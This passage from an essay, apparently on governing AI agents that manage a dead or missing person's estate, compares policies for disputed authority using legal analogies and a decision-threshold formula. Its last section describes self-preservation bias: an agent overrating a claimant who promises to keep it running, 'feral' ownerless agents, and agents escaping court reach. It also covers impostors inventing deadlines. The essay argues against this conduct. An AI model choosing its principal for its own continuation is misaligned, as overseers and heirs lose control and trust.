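All these caretakers answer to a court, but no court would be supervising Mara's agent in the first days after her death. Some countries require a human agent to act anyway. Indian Kanoon's *The Indian Contract Act, 1872* requires an agent whose principal has died to take all reasonable steps to protect the property for the dead person's representatives. Swiss law, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), says that if stopping would endanger the principal's interests, the agent must carry on until an heir or representative can take over. Germany's rule, in *Mandate,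 contract for the management of the affairs of another*, goes further by presuming that the agent's mandate survives the death.

Section 3.07(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement contains no such duty. An AI agent that simply lost its powers could be left unable to pay Mara's tax bill just after selling shares to cover it. The Swiss rule would let it make the payment.

### Four policies for the agent

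Stopping everything is safest if a thief has taken over Mara's account, since any further payment might be part of the theft. But a stopped agent doesn't renew the insurance on her boxes of original letters. If the insurance lapses and the storeroom floods a week later, whoever wins the dispute gets no payout for the ruined letters. Stopping whenever authority is disputed also lets anyone disable the agent just by making a claim.

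A gradual shutdown would do less harm than an abrupt one. When the agent in Hu and Long's design runs short of money, it moves from full operation to memorial duties, then to minimal upkeep of its archive, and finally to dormancy. A dispute could trigger similar steps.

Continuing with the last instructions works best when Mara is only out of reach. If she spends three weeks in hospital, she will want the agent to have paid her bills and followed her investment plan. California law partly protects such arrangements for certain missing people, such as soldiers. The version in Justia's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) treats anyone who deals with the missing person's agent as unaware of that person's death until the responsible department gives notice of its official finding.

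The policy does harm when the reason for an instruction no longer holds. Suppose Mara had told the agent to buy more shares in one small company every month, intending to review the plan in the spring. After her death nobody reviews it, and the agent keeps putting her savings into a failing business. Hu and Fangting call an agent that keeps running after losing its owner "feral". Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

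Requiring all the claimants to agree works for bills that nobody disputes. In case 3, both emulations and Mara's executor could approve the storage payments. But someone has to decide who counts as a claimant. If the digital replica in case 5 counts, its operator can block the payments until the executor offers a settlement. If Mara's creditors don't count, the others can agree to spend money that she owed. The guardianship act requires joint guardians to act unanimously, but a court chooses them first and can remove one who obstructs the rest.

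Rival claimants may agree to cooperate and still leave some questions unsettled. Maduro has been in US custody since January 2026, and by August Venezuela's government and opposition were working together to recover the gold. The Bank of England was still waiting for legal clarity on who would control the gold after its return, according to Sputnik's *Venezuela Wants to Reclaim $4Bln in Gold Reserves From Bank of England* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Financial Times report.

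The Bank's own policy is to preserve the property and refer the dispute to an outside body, which keeps every outcome possible. The Bank has also kept the gold while its value roughly doubled to $4 billion (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). But waiting can do harm. Two earthquakes in June killed thousands of people and caused economic damage equal to 6% of Venezuela's GDP (Padinger, 2026, *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold*). The government could not get the gold it wanted to pay for rebuilding.

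"Preserving" assets can also mean either keeping the same ones or protecting their value. If the Bank had sold the gold at the earlier price and held dollars, the eventual winner would have received about half as much. If the price had fallen instead, the sale would have looked prudent. Mara's agent should normally keep the investments she chose, because that doesn't require it to forecast the market.

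The table shows how an agent following each policy would handle four ordinary events.

| Event | Stop everything | Continue the last instructions | Act only if all agree | Preserve and refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storage bill arrives | No payment | The agent pays | The agent pays if nobody objects | The agent pays |
| Mara's plan calls for buying shares | No purchase | The agent buys | The agent buys if nobody objects | The agent keeps the cash |
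| A researcher asks for a letter Mara had agreed to share | No reply | The agent sends it | The agent sends it if nobody objects | The researcher waits for a ruling |
| One claimant orders a sale | No sale | No sale | The agent sells if nobody objects | The court decides |

The best default for Mara's agent is to preserve the fund and refer the dispute to a court, because a court can later correct most of what the agent has done. The freeze needs a time limit so that a claimant who never goes to court cannot prolong it indefinitely. In case 1, it should last only until Mara passes an identity check in person. Otherwise, anyone running a stolen scan could lock a living woman out of her savings. Legal fees could also use up a small fund, so most users would need a cheaper way to settle disputes than going to court.

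The agent can't always be neutral, however. If the fund pays for the emulation's computer in case 2 and the agent stops the payments, nobody may be left to argue for the emulation. Continuing the payments would cost the heirs money, but the agent should do so for a limited time because the sum would be modest and stopping could end the emulation. Pausing the emulation and storing its file would be cheaper, but the emulation couldn't talk to a lawyer while paused.

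### When a request is worth the risk

Some requests need a decision before a court can rule. Suppose the agent hears that Mara has died, and then receives a request from her account to do something today. Let *p* be the probability that Mara sent the request. Obeying it brings a benefit *b* if she did and a loss *l* if she didn't, while waiting brings a loss *w*.

The expected value of obeying is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and the value of waiting is −*w*. Obeying is better only if

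*p* > (*l* − *w*) / (*b* + *l*).

These numbers are invented. Suppose the sender asks the agent to release private letters for a book that goes to press tonight. Let *b* = 10 and *w* = 2, and let *l* = 50 because nobody can undo publication. The agent should obey only if *p* is above 48/60, or 0.8. If the sender asks it to move savings into an account from which it can recover them for a fee, *l* might be 5, and the threshold drops to 3/15, or 0.2. In the earlier example of a message arriving after a death report, the chance that Mara was alive was 0.11, so the agent should refuse both requests.

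This formula assumes that waiting loses the benefit for good. If the agent can check the sender's identity and still carry out the request tomorrow, waiting is worth *pb* − *w*, and the threshold rises to 1 − *w*/*l*.

| Request | Threshold if today is the last chance | Threshold if the request can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the letters (*l* = 50) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Move the savings (*l* = 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

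An impostor can therefore lower the threshold by inventing a deadline. The agent should confirm the deadline with someone else, such as the publisher.

Low thresholds also cause trouble when there are several claimants. Even if only one can be genuine, as many as four could each have a probability above 0.2. They could then move the savings back and forth, with a fee each time. The agent should use the calculation only for requests that no other credible claimant opposes.

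### When the doubt is about which theory is right

In the example, either Mara sent the message or someone else did, and a visit to her house might settle which. In case 2, the agent could know every relevant fact, including how the clinic made the scan and that Mara's body is dead, and still not know whether the emulation is Mara. A committed animalist would put *p* near zero, and someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough would put it near one. No past cases are on record that could show which of them is better at estimating *p*.

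Averaging philosophers' answers would only measure how they are divided. Polling the public wouldn't give a reliable number either, because people's answers depend heavily on how someone describes the case.

The theories also disagree about how good or bad each choice would be. On the living-body view, obeying the emulation gives a stranger control of Mara's money. On the view that every copy inherits authority, obeying one of two emulations is partly right, so "genuine" is a matter of degree. To compare these gains and losses, the agent would need a common scale, which the theories don't provide.

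The calculation can still help if people who disagree about *p* fall on the same side of the threshold. Someone who puts *p* at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.7 would both let the agent move the savings if today were the last chance, and neither would let it publish the letters. The committed animalist, however, would not let the agent take either action.

A court can end the dispute while philosophers still disagree, and waiting for them to agree is unlikely to help. In the Venezuelan case, one of the first issues for the English courts was whom the British government recognised as president, which they could answer without investigating the election. Similarly, a court could decide who has legal authority over Mara's property without deciding whether the emulation is Mara.

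### Whether an agent should choose its own principal

The agent's judgement could also affect its own future. Suppose one emulation promises to keep it running for ten years with a larger budget, while the executor plans to close the account. Even if the agent doesn't want anything, training that rewarded it for completing long projects might make it tend to overrate whichever claimant would let the projects continue. Hu and Fangting describe a similar effect without any training, in which the behaviour that survives among ownerless agents is whatever pays for their computing.

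Even a small bias in the agent's probability estimate could lead it to choose the worse option. If the evidence in the publishing example supports a probability of 0.7 but the agent estimates 0.81, it will release the letters. The expected value of releasing them is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, compared with −2 for waiting. An auditor might find it hard to show that 0.81 was wrong.

Section 8.02 of the Restatement forbids a human agent to use their position to acquire a material benefit from a third party. But if the emulation offers Mara's agent a larger budget, the agent can't tell whether the offer comes from a third party, because it doesn't yet know whether the emulation is its principal.

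The guardianship act is a better model. It allows a relative or someone who stands to benefit from the appointment to become guardian, but a court makes the choice after considering any conflict of interest, and a public official supervises the guardian. Mara's agent could likewise leave the choice to whoever decides the dispute, and give them its records and a list of anything the claimants have offered it. The agent's provider shouldn't decide either, because the provider earns more if the account stays open.

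An agent has to make some decisions about whom to obey, such as when it accepts a password or checks a court order, but it makes them under rules that someone else set. If it can't tell from those rules whom to obey, it should preserve the property and ask for a decision.

When no court will hear the case, or the agent runs on a blockchain beyond any court's practical reach, the agent should keep paying the essential bills while the money lasts, then store the archive and shut down. This could waste a large fund, but if an agent could choose its own principal whenever no court was available, it could gain by moving out of the courts' reach.
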